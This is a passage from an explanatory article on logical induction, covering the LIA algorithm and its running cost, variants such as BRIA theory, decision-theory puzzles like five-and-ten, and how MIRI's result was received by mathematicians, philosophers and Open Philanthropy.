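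Brouwer's theorem does not provide a way to find the fixed point, and applying the adjustment rule repeatedly may not reach it. In the toy example, a price that starts at 0.5 alternates between 0.8 and 0.5 forever. MarketMaker therefore uses a brute-force search that goes through all lists of rational prices one at a time, calculates the firm's gain in every assignment of truth values, and stops at the first list for which the gain is never more than 2^(−n) dollars. The fixed point may involve irrational numbers, but rational prices close enough to it pass the test, so the search always ends.

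In the toy example, the tolerance on day 2 is 25 cents. A price of 50 cents would pass, because the firm would gain at most 15 cents. By day 10, the tolerance is below a tenth of a cent, and only prices between about 64.9 and 65.1 cents would pass. The firm's total gains over all days stay below $1.

### Why no efficient trader wins

Suppose an efficiently computable trader exploited LIA's prices. It would be trader k for some k, and some budget b would be large enough to leave its orders unchanged. The copy of trader k with budget b would then have unlimited gains. The firm receives a fraction 2^(−k−b) of those gains, and the rest of the firm can lose at most $2, so the firm's gains would also be unlimited. But MarketMaker keeps the firm's gains below $1 in every world. No such trader can therefore exist, so LIA satisfies the logical induction criterion.

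The same proof limits how much each trader can win. If a copy with weight 2^(−k−b) were ever 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead, the firm would be at least $1 ahead, which MarketMaker prevents. For the tenth trader on the list with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. For the thousandth trader with a budget of $1, it has 302 digits. On a list of all programs, any fairly sophisticated strategy is likely to come much later. LIA may correct its prices long before a trader has won so much, but the proof does not guarantee it.

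### What a day costs

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for LIA. They call the running time "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers, and they say they chose their definitions for clarity rather than efficiency. One can still see which steps grow explosively.

On day n, LIA runs n programs, each for as long as its polynomial allows. The limit might be n² steps for one program and n^100 for another. LIA then makes a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget up to an upper bound on the trader's possible losses, and this bound rises with the size of the orders.

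The number of worlds grows faster. If the traders trade 20 sentences between them, there are about a million ways to assign "true" and "false" to those sentences, and with 100 sentences there are about 10^30. Budgeter tries out truth values for the basic sentences in the theorems listed so far to find which assignments agree with those theorems. MarketMaker has not set the prices yet, so it needs the scaled order as a function of the prices instead of a fixed number of shares. Budgeter therefore writes out a formula with a term for every plausible assignment.

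MarketMaker must evaluate the resulting formula at each price list it tries. Even if it tried only prices in whole cents, 20 sentences would give about 10^40 lists, and it would have to check each list under a million truth assignments. The tolerance also halves every day, so the search eventually needs steps finer than a cent.

Garrabrant and colleagues' slides list past requirements for good reasoning, including that it run in polynomial time, preferably quadratic. LIA as written does not meet this requirement. In the paper, they call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They also point out that LIA has no way to select which questions to work on. Someone who wants its probability for one conjecture has to run the whole market.

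The criterion requires none of these steps, and a different algorithm could meet it with less computation. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a tradeoff between how long an inductor takes to compute each day's prices and how many days the prices take to settle, but they leave its exact form as an open problem.

### No computable deadline

Suppose a logical inductor works over a theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, however efficient the inductor is, no program can compute, for every sentence φ and margin of error ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable.

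They show that a program that computed these deadlines could be used to decide whether any given sentence φ is provable, by running two searches side by side. One goes through all possible proofs and answers "yes" if it finds a proof of φ. The other goes through margins of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and answers "no" if, on some day after a margin's deadline, the price of φ is still no higher than 1 minus that margin.

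If φ is provable, the proof search eventually finds a proof, and the price search never finds a violation because the deadlines are correct. If φ is not provable, the proof search finds nothing, but the price search succeeds. A logical inductor's price can approach $1 only for a provable sentence, so the price of φ settles below $1, say at 0.97. With a margin of 1/50, a provable sentence's price must stay above 0.98 after the deadline, and the search will find a day when the price of φ does not. One of the two searches therefore always ends with the right answer. Since no program can decide provability in a theory of this kind, no program can compute the deadlines.

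If a sentence's price has stayed at 60 cents for a million days, there is in general no way to compute how much longer to wait before concluding that the sentence is unprovable. A mathematician waiting for a proof has the same problem, because a computable limit on the length of a sentence's shortest proof would make provability decidable. This argument rules out only a method that sets deadlines for every provable sentence, so useful bounds may still exist for restricted families of sentences.

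### Implementations and variants

Monastic Academy's *Logical induction in Python* is a small, runnable version of the algorithm. It follows the construction in the paper and, according to its documentation, puts simplicity before efficiency. At each step, the user supplies an observed sentence and a trading algorithm, and the package returns prices that protect against the traders supplied so far. The package demonstrates the budgeting and the price search, but because it does not go through all possible programs, its prices can reflect only the patterns that the user's traders look for.

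The sample output also shows how little the criterion requires on any given day. After one update, the price of "the sky is blue" is 1 and the price of "the sky is blue or the sky is green" is 0, which no coherent reasoner could accept. After the second update, the two prices are swapped.

The short post *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that some of a logical inductor's prices, taken alone, are secure against traders with more computing time. If we keep only the prices from day 2^(2^n) for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on (days 4, 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, ...), the resulting sequence is a logical inductor against exponential-time traders. If such a trader could exploit the selected prices, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by making the same trades on the selected days and none on the others. It would have enough time,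 because a polynomial in 2^(2^n) eventually exceeds any exponential limit the definition allows. But no polynomial-time trader can exploit the original market, so no exponential-time trader can exploit the selected prices. The added protection comes entirely from waiting longer for each price, and the method saves no computation.

The post *bounded oracle induction* attempts a more thorough reconstruction using a hypothetical device called a bounded reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions of the form "does program A output 1 with probability greater than p?", where A has a time limit and may also consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. This freedom prevents contradictions when a program queries the oracle about itself, much as continuity does in LIA.

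In this variant, the day's beliefs form a probability distribution over strings of bits, so they are coherent as probabilities from the start. To draw a string, the algorithm occasionally picks one purely at random. Otherwise, it picks a random program and a budget, with a budget of b dollars having probability 2^(−b). The program names a condition on the bits, and the algorithm draws a string from its own distribution, restricted to strings that meet the condition. Each trader in effect spreads a dollar over the possible strings each day, and it receives the fraction it put on the true string divided by the market's probability for that string. If the market gives a condition a 25% probability and a trader puts its whole dollar on it, the trader receives $4 if the condition holds and nothing if it fails, just as if it had bought four shares at 25 cents each.

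A companion post, *oracle induction proofs*, shows that no trader running in fewer than f(t) steps on day t can exploit the new market. The proof resembles the one for LIA, with budgets, a weighted combination of traders, and a cap of 2^(−t) dollars on what the combination can gain on day t. The post also works out how long the programs that the oracle answers questions about may need to run. If l is the position of the most distant bit under consideration on day t, the limit is of the order of

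l³ + t³l² + l·f + f·log f

steps. With about t² steps for each trader and l = 2t, this grows as t⁵. But the analysis counts each call to the oracle as a single step, and the algorithm uses the oracle to test whether logical formulas can be true at all, a task for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. The expensive work has moved into the oracle, so the formula is not a practical running time.

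The variant also may not keep all the properties of a logical inductor. Its traders can lose at most $1 a day. Almost all the traders in the original proofs can work within that limit, but the proofs of two theorems use traders that need adapting. *Bounded oracle induction* conjectures that suitable replacements exist.

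## How mathematicians, philosophers and funders judged the result

In October 2016, a month after the logical induction paper came out, a participant in *Ask MIRI Anything*, an online session on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked how someone with only college-level mathematics should evaluate MIRI's work. MIRI (2016) treated whether it was working on the right problems for reducing AI risk as a separate question from whether it was making reasonable progress on them. Most of the praise for logical induction was for progress on a mathematical problem, while most of the doubts were about whether solving that problem would make AI safer.

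### What the first readers praised

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies computational complexity, endorsed the paper early, in one paragraph of a news round-up on his blog, *Stuff That's Happened* (Aaronson 2016). He called it "major" and "sophisticated", and said it addressed a question his readers kept raising about how to assign sensible probabilities to claims about remote digits of pi. He hoped that mathematicians, logicians, economists and AI researchers would give it the attention it deserved, but he didn't discuss whether it would help with AI safety. He was well placed to judge the mathematics, since he had earlier argued that any account of logical uncertainty must involve computational complexity, an argument that Garrabrant and colleagues call compelling.

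Yuan's post on the *n-Category Café*, a group blog about mathematics and philosophy, was longer and more enthusiastic. Yuan found it remarkable that a logical inductor gives high probabilities to true statements long before anyone proves them, and surprising that such a weak condition on betting had so many consequences. He hoped, "very speculatively", that the theory would clarify how mathematicians use probability to argue about open conjectures. His example was Boklan and Conway's argument that nobody will find another Fermat prime, a prime of the form 2^(2^n) + 1, such as 17 or 257. The simplest version of such an argument starts from the estimate that a large number N has a 1/ln N chance of being prime. This chance halves at each step in the Fermat sequence, so the chances for all the remaining numbers add up to very little. The argument isn't a proof, because each number is either prime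 or not, but a theory of logical uncertainty might explain why it is still persuasive.

### Objections from philosophy

David Corfield, who had written a book chapter on Bayesian reasoning in mathematics, was less satisfied. He was most interested in how a mathematician arrives at a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, and he concluded that readers should expect little from LIA on this question because it cannot choose which questions to work on.

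Corfield thought that much of the answer lay in analogy. Leonhard Euler, for instance, treated the function (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial that he could factor using its roots. By comparing the product with the usual series for the function, he found that the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6. The theorem that justifies the factoring, due to Karl Weierstrass, came much later. Corfield wanted to know what about the resemblance to polynomials made Euler trust it.

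Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that a logical inductor does detect analogies in a certain sense. Suppose a fast program can write out two lists of hard sentences, one for each of two areas of mathematics, and that the nth sentences on the two lists are usually both true or both false. The market's prices for the two sentences in each pair will then approach each other, except where pricing them differently predicts the truth better. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting, but doubted that many real analogies come as two lists that match sentence by sentence. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and added that if mathematicians have a repeatable mental procedure for making good guesses, a fast program could presumably use it to trade, and the market would have to become at least as accurate as they are.

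This second reply covers more cases, but it still requires a long series of guesses. Euler made one guess about one function, so a trader that used his insight could win only a limited sum, which the criterion allows a market to lose. Yuan instead told Corfield that how people use analogies is probably a matter for cognitive science, whereas the paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason.

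Matt Leifer, commenting on Aaronson's post, thought that "Logical Induction" solved a pseudo-problem. People usually take the Dutch book argument to forbid any bet that is certain to lose. Leifer took it to forbid only bets that the person believes are certain to lose, so a mathematician can rationally bet against the Riemann hypothesis even if it follows from the axioms. He accepted that this weakens the usual laws of probability. For example, a person must set P(A or B) equal to P(A) + P(B) only if she believes that A and B exclude each other. She may believe this of "the next car will be red" and "the next car will be green" until she sees a red car with green racing stripes.

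Leifer's proposal resembles Hacking's idea of personal possibility, and Eells's objection to Hacking also applies to it. Leifer still saw some value in the result. He compared it to the theorem on exchangeability, which says, roughly, that someone who thinks the order of a series of observations doesn't matter is committed to learning from their frequencies. He thought logical induction similarly describes beliefs that commit a person to inductive reasoning about mathematics, but doesn't show that every rational person must hold them.

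Another commenter, Corey, defended the paper by arguing that its audience wanted to understand provably safe AI and therefore needed probabilities for sentences in a formal system. But MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, commenting on the forum as So8res, said that MIRI was not really researching "provable AI" and wanted systems that reason in a principled and understandable way (*All of So8res's Comments + Replies*).

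### The first grant

While Garrabrant and his co-authors were still writing up logical induction, Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked for recent work that MIRI considered especially noteworthy, and received four papers and one unpublished result, logical induction. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. MIRI asked the funder to keep the unpublished result confidential and presented it in person to Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI risk, and Paul Christiano, a technical adviser who had collaborated with MIRI. Dewey and Christiano each wrote a review.

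The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although they rated one paper, on theorem provers that reason about themselves, more highly. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers also doubted that the research mattered for safety. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

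Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews* (2016) covered earlier papers, but some of the criticisms also apply to logical induction. Three of the reviews assessed "Inductive Coherence", a paper by Garrabrant and others on assigning probabilities that respect logical relations. One outside reviewer pointed out that the paper's algorithm takes doubly exponential time. The reviewer also suspected that no program could tell a decision-maker how close a sentence's current probability was to its final value. Garrabrant and colleagues later proved a closely related result, that no program can compute a time by which a logical inductor's probabilities will have settled.

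One of the funder's advisers made a criticism that bears more directly on safety. "Inductive Coherence" guarantees that a system will eventually recognise certain patterns, but the adviser argued that a system can miss patterns and still be perfectly safe if it knows how uncertain it is. A system that meets the guarantee might also, with limited computing power, be certain of something it hasn't proved. The adviser preferred research like the work on double Q-learning, which identified and fixed a specific flaw in a real system, the tendency of a popular learning algorithm to overestimate how good its situation is. The criticism also applies to logical induction, since a logical inductor may hold absurd beliefs for any finite time.

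Logical induction did meet two of the reviewers' other wishes. A second outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms did not, and logical inductors do learn sensible probabilities for remote digits of pi. Logical induction also reconciled two notions of good reasoning. The adviser had thought MIRI's difficulty in reconciling them might be the most interesting part of the project, and could imagine it leading to something more exciting.

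Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers, but decided against this mainly because of its reservations about the research. It gave the smaller sum partly because it was unsure of its own technical assessment. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and to compensate staff for the time they had spent on the review.

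### Enthusiasm from people close to MIRI

In its appeal to donors that autumn, MIRI mentioned the new paper and referred readers to Aaronson's blog for discussion. Gregory Lewis, a forum member, was unconvinced. He was more worried by the funder's low opinion of the quality of MIRI's work than by its doubts about the work's relevance, because he thought a field as uncertain as AI safety should try many approaches. He called the excitement over logical induction promising, but noted that the people blogging about it were former MIRI staff or already in its sphere of influence.

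Soares replied that he didn't think MIRI had ever worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms. Lewis apologised in case he had overstated that connection, and asked about the other blogger, Yuan. Soares confirmed that Yuan had done an unpaid internship at MIRI in 2013, attended three of its early workshops, and occasionally tutored its staff for pay. These ties make Yuan's enthusiasm weaker evidence that mathematicians in general would find the result important. They don't affect whether the theorems are true, since anyone with the training can check the proofs.

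Soares and Lewis also disagreed about Open Philanthropy's review. Soares blamed a miscommunication. He said that MIRI had submitted some of the papers because the tension between them led to logical induction, not because they were technically hard, and that he had warned Open Philanthropy that outside reviewers would probably not be impressed. Lewis thought this was a surprising mistake for an organisation whose technical quality was in doubt. Dewey had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda, and he and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. If even they remained unconvinced, Lewis wrote in the exchange among So8res's comments, the simpler explanation was that MIRI was "barking up the wrong tree" or not doing much good research. He added that if the logical induction result took off, it would probably settle the matter.

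### MIRI's own appraisal

Asked in the October session which parts of MIRI's strategy the unexpected progress had changed, Soares, posting as So8res, said the result had increased his confidence in MIRI's "vague" mathematical intuitions and in its way of approaching big, vague problems. It had not changed his strategy much, partly because he had already been relying on those intuitions and partly because it "isn't that big a result". He called it mathematically exciting and said it answered several old philosophical questions, but it was "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level". He saw it as one step towards understanding good reasoning, and not terribly useful in isolation.

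Soares had some grounds for being encouraged. In 2015 he named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. The first on his list was asymptotically good reasoning under logical uncertainty. He also said he would become less confident in the approach if it produced no results of this calibre in that time. Garrabrant found logical induction about a year later, and Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems, or maybe three. Because Soares had set the goals, the deadline and the consequence of failure in advance, the result is better evidence than a success identified only afterwards.

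The logical induction theorem is mainly evidence that MIRI's researchers can turn a vague problem into a theorem. Their method also depends on choosing problems whose solutions will help to align AI, and they could have proved the theorem even if they had chosen badly. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 30% chance that MIRI can solve the problems it sets itself, and a 10% chance that the solutions would help with alignment. Multiplying the two gives a 3% chance of useful success. An impressive theorem might raise the first figure to 60%, but it gives no reason to change the second. The overall chance would then double to 6%, and the funder could still reasonably think that the research will probably not help.

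One result should not change even the first figure too much. Soares decided what counted as serious progress, and a single researcher had the idea while walking to work. Several more results of this kind from different people would be much stronger evidence for the method.

Another answer in the MIRI session contains a forecast of how other researchers would receive the paper, with AIXI as the point of comparison. AIXI is a theoretical model of a perfectly rational agent that combines Solomonoff induction with decision-making, and no computer can run it. The forecaster considered machine learning researchers who find AIXI useful and who spend a couple of hours on logical induction, and gave a 70% chance that at least 40% of them would find it at least a third as interesting or useful as AIXI. Among mathematicians interested in both Bayesian reasoning and Gödel's theorem, the forecaster expected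 about half to find it quite interesting. The forecaster also thought that machine learning researchers who had no use for Solomonoff induction would probably not find logical induction compelling either. The forecast could therefore come true even if hardly anyone in machine learning ever used the result.

### The second grant

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This annual amount was two and a half times the first grant and not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016. It had planned to look at MIRI again in depth after two years, and said the main reason for acting sooner was a "very positive review" of logical induction by a machine learning researcher.

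Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but it took the review seriously because the researcher was interested in AI safety and because at least one of its close advisers, and the machine learning community in general, considered the person outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The review is some evidence that people other than MIRI's friends admired the result, but it is one person's opinion, and the grant announcement does not explain what the reviewer liked.

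Open Philanthropy's other advisers remained unconvinced. Taking their opinions and arguments together, it was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it found a "much more robust" case for a weaker claim, that the research had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work on AI safety. This is close to the reasoning in the example above, where a low estimate doubles and remains low. Dewey set out his own doubts about this kind of research in 2017.

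Open Philanthropy also increased its grant partly because it had funded other groups. In 2016, it had made few grants in AI safety and worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a strong endorsement. By 2017 it had made several more, and the worry had faded. It also said that it would not normally give a laboratory this much because of one good review. Logical induction alone therefore changed the funder's mind less than the size of the increase suggests.

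In 2016 Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that the funder's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. The decision meant that Lewis lost. The winner got to choose a charity to receive the money, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis took some comfort in thinking that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed.

### Publication and citations

Garrabrant and colleagues posted the full paper online on 12 September 2016 and added it to the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity, an online archive of research reports, nine days later. They revised the paper four times, most recently in December 2020. MIRI said in the October session that it was submitting the paper for publication. The computer science bibliography dblp lists the full paper as a preprint.

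The shorter version appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. It omits the proofs, which are in the long paper. Garrabrant and colleagues are restrained in their claims, calling logical induction a "partial solution" and saying that the criterion captures a portion of what good reasoning about logical facts involves. They list twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted, and explain that they designed logical inductors to have only two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and that the other ten follow. They admit that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and leave room for a more principled account.

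MIRI did not prioritize academic publication. When asked about the year's biggest mistakes, a staff member in the MIRI session said MIRI had probably spent too much time writing up results, and gave "Logical Induction" as an example of a paper they could have written faster and made shorter. Soares thought MIRI's work rarely suited academic journals because MIRI deliberately chose questions academics were unlikely to study and approached them from unusual angles.

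Longterm Wiki's *Logical Inductors*, a reference page on the paper, listed 39 citations in April 2026 and marked one as influential. This count is only a rough guide because it comes from a secondary site, and it doesn't distinguish papers that build on the result from those that mention it in passing. If the count is about right, other researchers have cited the paper roughly four times a year.

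## Use in theories of agents and decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues judge a reasoner's beliefs by how computationally hard it is to win bets against them, but they don't explain how the reasoner should act. An obvious design is an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate how well each available action would turn out, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) showed that such an agent can fail at a trivially easy choice. Some researchers have since tried to repair the agent, while others have built theories of choice that don't use the inductor's probabilities.

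### Five dollars or ten

Every day, an agent can take $5 or $10. The five gives it a utility of 0.5, and the ten gives it a utility of 1. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate its own expected utility given that it takes the five, and given that it takes the ten. It takes the five if the estimate for the five is higher, and otherwise takes the ten. Garrabrant showed that with some logical inductors, this agent settles on the five.

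The estimate for each action is a ratio of two prices. Suppose the market gives a probability of 0.1% to "the agent takes the ten" and 0.001% to "the agent takes the ten and gets a utility of 1". The ratio is 1%, so the agent expects a utility of about 0.01 from the ten. It therefore takes the five, which makes the low probability of taking the ten accurate. The price of 0.001% is still too low, since the ten always brings a utility of 1, but the error is only about a tenth of a cent per share. A trader could exploit an error that stayed this large every day, but both prices can shrink towards zero fast enough to limit the trader's profit while their ratio stays at 1%.

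Garrabrant builds the bad market by giving most of the wealth to one trader that sells conditional contracts. For example, it might sell for one cent a contract that pays the agent's utility in dollars if the agent takes the ten, and refunds the cent if the agent takes the five. A trader with better estimates buys the contract, since it would pay a dollar if the agent took the ten. But the agent takes the five, so the buyer gets the cent back and neither trader gains or loses. The wealthy trader's bets about the five are accurate, so it keeps its money and can make the same offer the next day.

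This is a worst case, and Garrabrant does not claim that a typical logical inductor would behave this way. In a comment on the post, the researcher Sam Eisenstat explained that logical inductors' behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so theorists often imagine a hostile trader with enough money instead. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in very capable agents, but called the question difficult.

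Eisenstat also proposed a repair for this example. The agent's utility function is simple enough that taking the ten can be proved to yield a utility of 1. If the inductor must give probability 1 to everything already proved and obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day, the two prices in the ratio are equal and the agent takes the ten. However, he noted that the logical inductor was meant to handle decisions whose consequences the agent can't prove.

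### Exploration and its costs

Another repair makes the agent try every action occasionally. The agent takes the ten whenever the market's probability that it will do so falls below 1%, and it treats the five the same way. A probability that stayed below 1% would be wrong every day, so it hovers around 1%, and even an agent that would otherwise take the five takes the ten about 1% of the time. On those days the contracts conditional on taking the ten pay out, and traders who misjudge the ten lose money. Garrabrant reports that this agent learns to take the ten on all but about 1% of days.

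An agent that makes a thousand decisions under this rule will try an action it considers terrible about ten times, when even one try may be too many. Exploration also gives the wrong answer when the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose the agent scores a point for each dollar it takes, plus 100 times the market's probability that it will take the five. (Dividing the total by 1,000 keeps utility between 0 and 1.) If the agent nearly always takes the ten, the market's probability for the five is about 1%, and its usual score is 10 + 1 = 11. If it nearly always takes the five, its usual score is 5 + 99 = 104.

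The agent ends up with 11. The market cannot predict on which days the agent will explore, so its probability for the five is the same whichever action the agent then tries. On any given day, taking the ten therefore earns five more points than taking the five would have. The agent learns this and chooses the ten, even though it would earn over nine times as much by consistently taking the five. Garrabrant compares the case to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a predictor rewards people whom it expects to turn down money they could take. The same difficulty makes the agent defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

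His other obstacle remains even if the predictor can foresee the exploration. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, but the predictor does not. On heads, the agent scores one point for each dollar it takes. On tails, it also gets up to 100 points, depending on the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the five if the coin had landed heads. The best policy is to take the five on heads and the ten on tails, which scores 5 or 110, for an average of 57.5. But once the agent has seen heads, taking the five only lowers its score by five points, so it takes the ten. The predictor assigns a high probability to this, and the agent averages about 10.

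Before the coin toss, the agent would pay to bind itself to the better policy. Under updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its whole policy using the beliefs it held before seeing any evidence. A Bayesian agent can do this by returning to its prior. A logical inductor's early prices can't serve as that prior because they may be absurd, and Garrabrant knew of no way to combine the updateless approach with logical uncertainty.

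*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* modifies the market instead of the agent. Each trader takes a possible action as input and predicts what the world would be like if the agent took it, and the algorithm keeps separate beliefs for each action. Traders earn money for correct predictions about actions the agent didn't take. Settling these bets requires some record of what would have happened, which is the information that was missing in the first place.

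### Hypotheses that make promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, do not try to estimate the value of actions the agent doesn't take. Their agent faces a series of decision problems, each a finite list of options. It picks one option from each list and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards of the other options are undefined.

They motivate this choice with a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The safe option pays 0.5 for certain. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this same problem, and nothing otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it would choose. If it knew it would choose the safe option, the risky one would be worth 1 and it would switch. If it knew it would choose the risky option, that option would be worth nothing and it would switch back.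 Therefore, no agent can satisfy the standard theory on this problem.

Oesterheld and colleagues require the agent to announce an estimate of its reward each time it chooses. A *hypothesis* is a rival adviser, which recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. It *outpromises* the agent when its promise is higher than the agent's own estimate. An agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions:

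- It does not overestimate: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis outpromises it infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often by following its recommendation. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward on these tests minus the total promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which it outpromises the agent.

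If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate, the agent may ignore it only finitely many times. The agent may reject such hypotheses only if they keep failing their tests. As in logical induction, the requirement covers a chosen class of hypotheses, such as all those that run within a given time limit.

These conditions solve the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the agent keeps taking the five and estimating 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends the ten and promises 1 is promising more than that estimate every day, so the agent has to test it. Each test pays exactly the promised 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at zero and the agent has no grounds to reject it. The agent's estimate must therefore reach 1 on all but finitely many days. Since the agent can't overestimate on average, it has to take the ten on nearly all of those days. The wealthy trader in Garrabrant's example has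 no counterpart here, because a hypothesis gains nothing by predicting a low reward for an option that is never tried.

In the adversarial offer, a hypothesis that recommends the safe option and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always correct. The agent must therefore earn at least 0.5 on average, which it can do only by choosing the safe option nearly every time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version: if some fast program can identify an option and a reward that the option always gives when chosen, a BRIA will earn at least that reward on average in the limit. BRIAs therefore take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor is reliable.

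The harder version, with 11 or 104 points, is still not fully solved. Suppose a BRIA usually takes the ten. If the market can't predict when the agent will test the five, each test scores only about 6 points, so any hypothesis that recommends the five and promises 100 fails, and the agent may reject it forever. If the market can predict the tests, the five scores about 105 on those days and the agent has to switch. The conditions do not determine which case applies.

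### Betting on pi and playing games

In the example closest to logical induction, the agent chooses on each day t between a ticket that pays the binary digit of pi in position 2^t and a sure payment x, which varies from day to day. If no available computation can predict these digits better than chance, the agent should take the ticket when x is below 0.5 and the sure payment when x is above it. Oesterheld and colleagues show how the conditions produce this behaviour. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises x always earns what it promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 0.49 earns 0.5 on average, so its record keeps rising and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The same holds for promises closer to 0.5, such as 0.499. The agent's estimate must therefore approach or exceed the larger of x and 0.5.

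The agent then has to earn that much. If x alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, always taking the sure payment earns 0.45 on average, and always taking the ticket earns 0.5. To average 0.55, the agent has to take the ticket when x is 0.3 and the payment when x is 0.6. The theorem for this case covers any payoffs that look random to a reasoner with the agent's computing power, under a precise definition of randomness that probability theorists consider fairly weak. The theorem doesn't establish when the agent will start to choose well.

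Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, in games between two such agents, for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, there are BRIAs whose play comes as close to that pattern as one likes. For example, consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0.75 if they cooperate and 0.25 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.25 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives both players more than that, so two BRIAs can cooperate nearly always.

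In the construction, both agents estimate a reward of 0.5 and cooperate in, say, 98% of rounds, so they receive more than they estimate. They use the remaining rounds for tests, during which the other player defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises a reward of 0.9 receives only 0.25, so its record falls by 0.65 per test. Neither agent ever tests such a hypothesis while the other cooperates, so its record never includes the reward of 1 that defecting would then bring.

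The theorem shows only that cooperation is possible. The two agents coordinate their tests because the proof builds them as a pair, and the theorem also allows pairs that defect in nearly every round. The theory does not predict which outcome separately designed agents would reach. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld discussed his wider interest in how powerful AI systems with conflicting aims might cooperate.

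*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* studies games with finitely many players and actions, in which the players take their beliefs from a logical inductor whose market sets prices for the possible outcomes. A correlated equilibrium is a pattern of joint play in which no player, knowing only its own part, could gain by switching to another action. Prices are well calibrated if, for example, claims priced at 70 cents turn out true about 70% of the time. Well-calibrated prices push play towards such patterns, because a player who responds to the prices responds to how the others really play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such pattern is mutual defection. This is one of the few results about agents whose proof relies on the logical induction criterion.

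### What the theory borrows and what it costs

BRIA theory follows the outline of logical induction. It defines an agent as rational if no critic in a class of efficient critics can find fault with it indefinitely. But hypotheses replace traders, options replace sentences, and the rewards the agent receives replace the value of shares in possible worlds. Oesterheld and colleagues say that Garrabrant's framework partly inspired their theory. They conjecture that one could construct a BRIA from a logical inductor with some randomization, but none of their theorems depends on the logical induction criterion. They also leave open whether some stronger form of their conditions would make the agent's beliefs coherent, as a logical inductor's are in the limit.

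Their algorithm is much simpler than LIA. Each hypothesis has an account, and in every round the hypotheses bid for control of the decision. Each bids the reward it promises or its whole balance, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward. If a hypothesis with 50 cents promises 0.9, it can bid only 50 cents. If it wins and the reward is 0.2, it has 20 cents left. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that a run of bad luck can't exclude it forever. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n·i²) dollars in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without limit, while the combined allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

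The agent doesn't have to search through price lists or find a fixed point. If the hypotheses run in time g(t), the agent can run in g(t) times a factor that grows as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent can't run within the hypotheses' time limit. If it could, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

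*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes logical induction as a starting point for a theory of bounded rationality, but one that puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs. BRIA theory improves on the second point by giving the agent's running time almost exactly, but it does not bound how long learning takes. For example, with the allowance above, the number of rounds before hypothesis 100 could bid a full dollar from its allowance alone has more than 4,300 digits.

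Testing is dangerous because the agent has to follow some very bad advice. Unlike the agent that explores 1% of the time, a BRIA can test a failing hypothesis less and less often. Over a million rounds, hypothesis 1 receives about $14, so if each failed test costs it 50 cents, it can pay for fewer than 30. However, the theory treats each reward as the only consequence of a choice and assumes that another problem always follows, so it cannot represent an irreversible action.

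### Demski on changing one's mind

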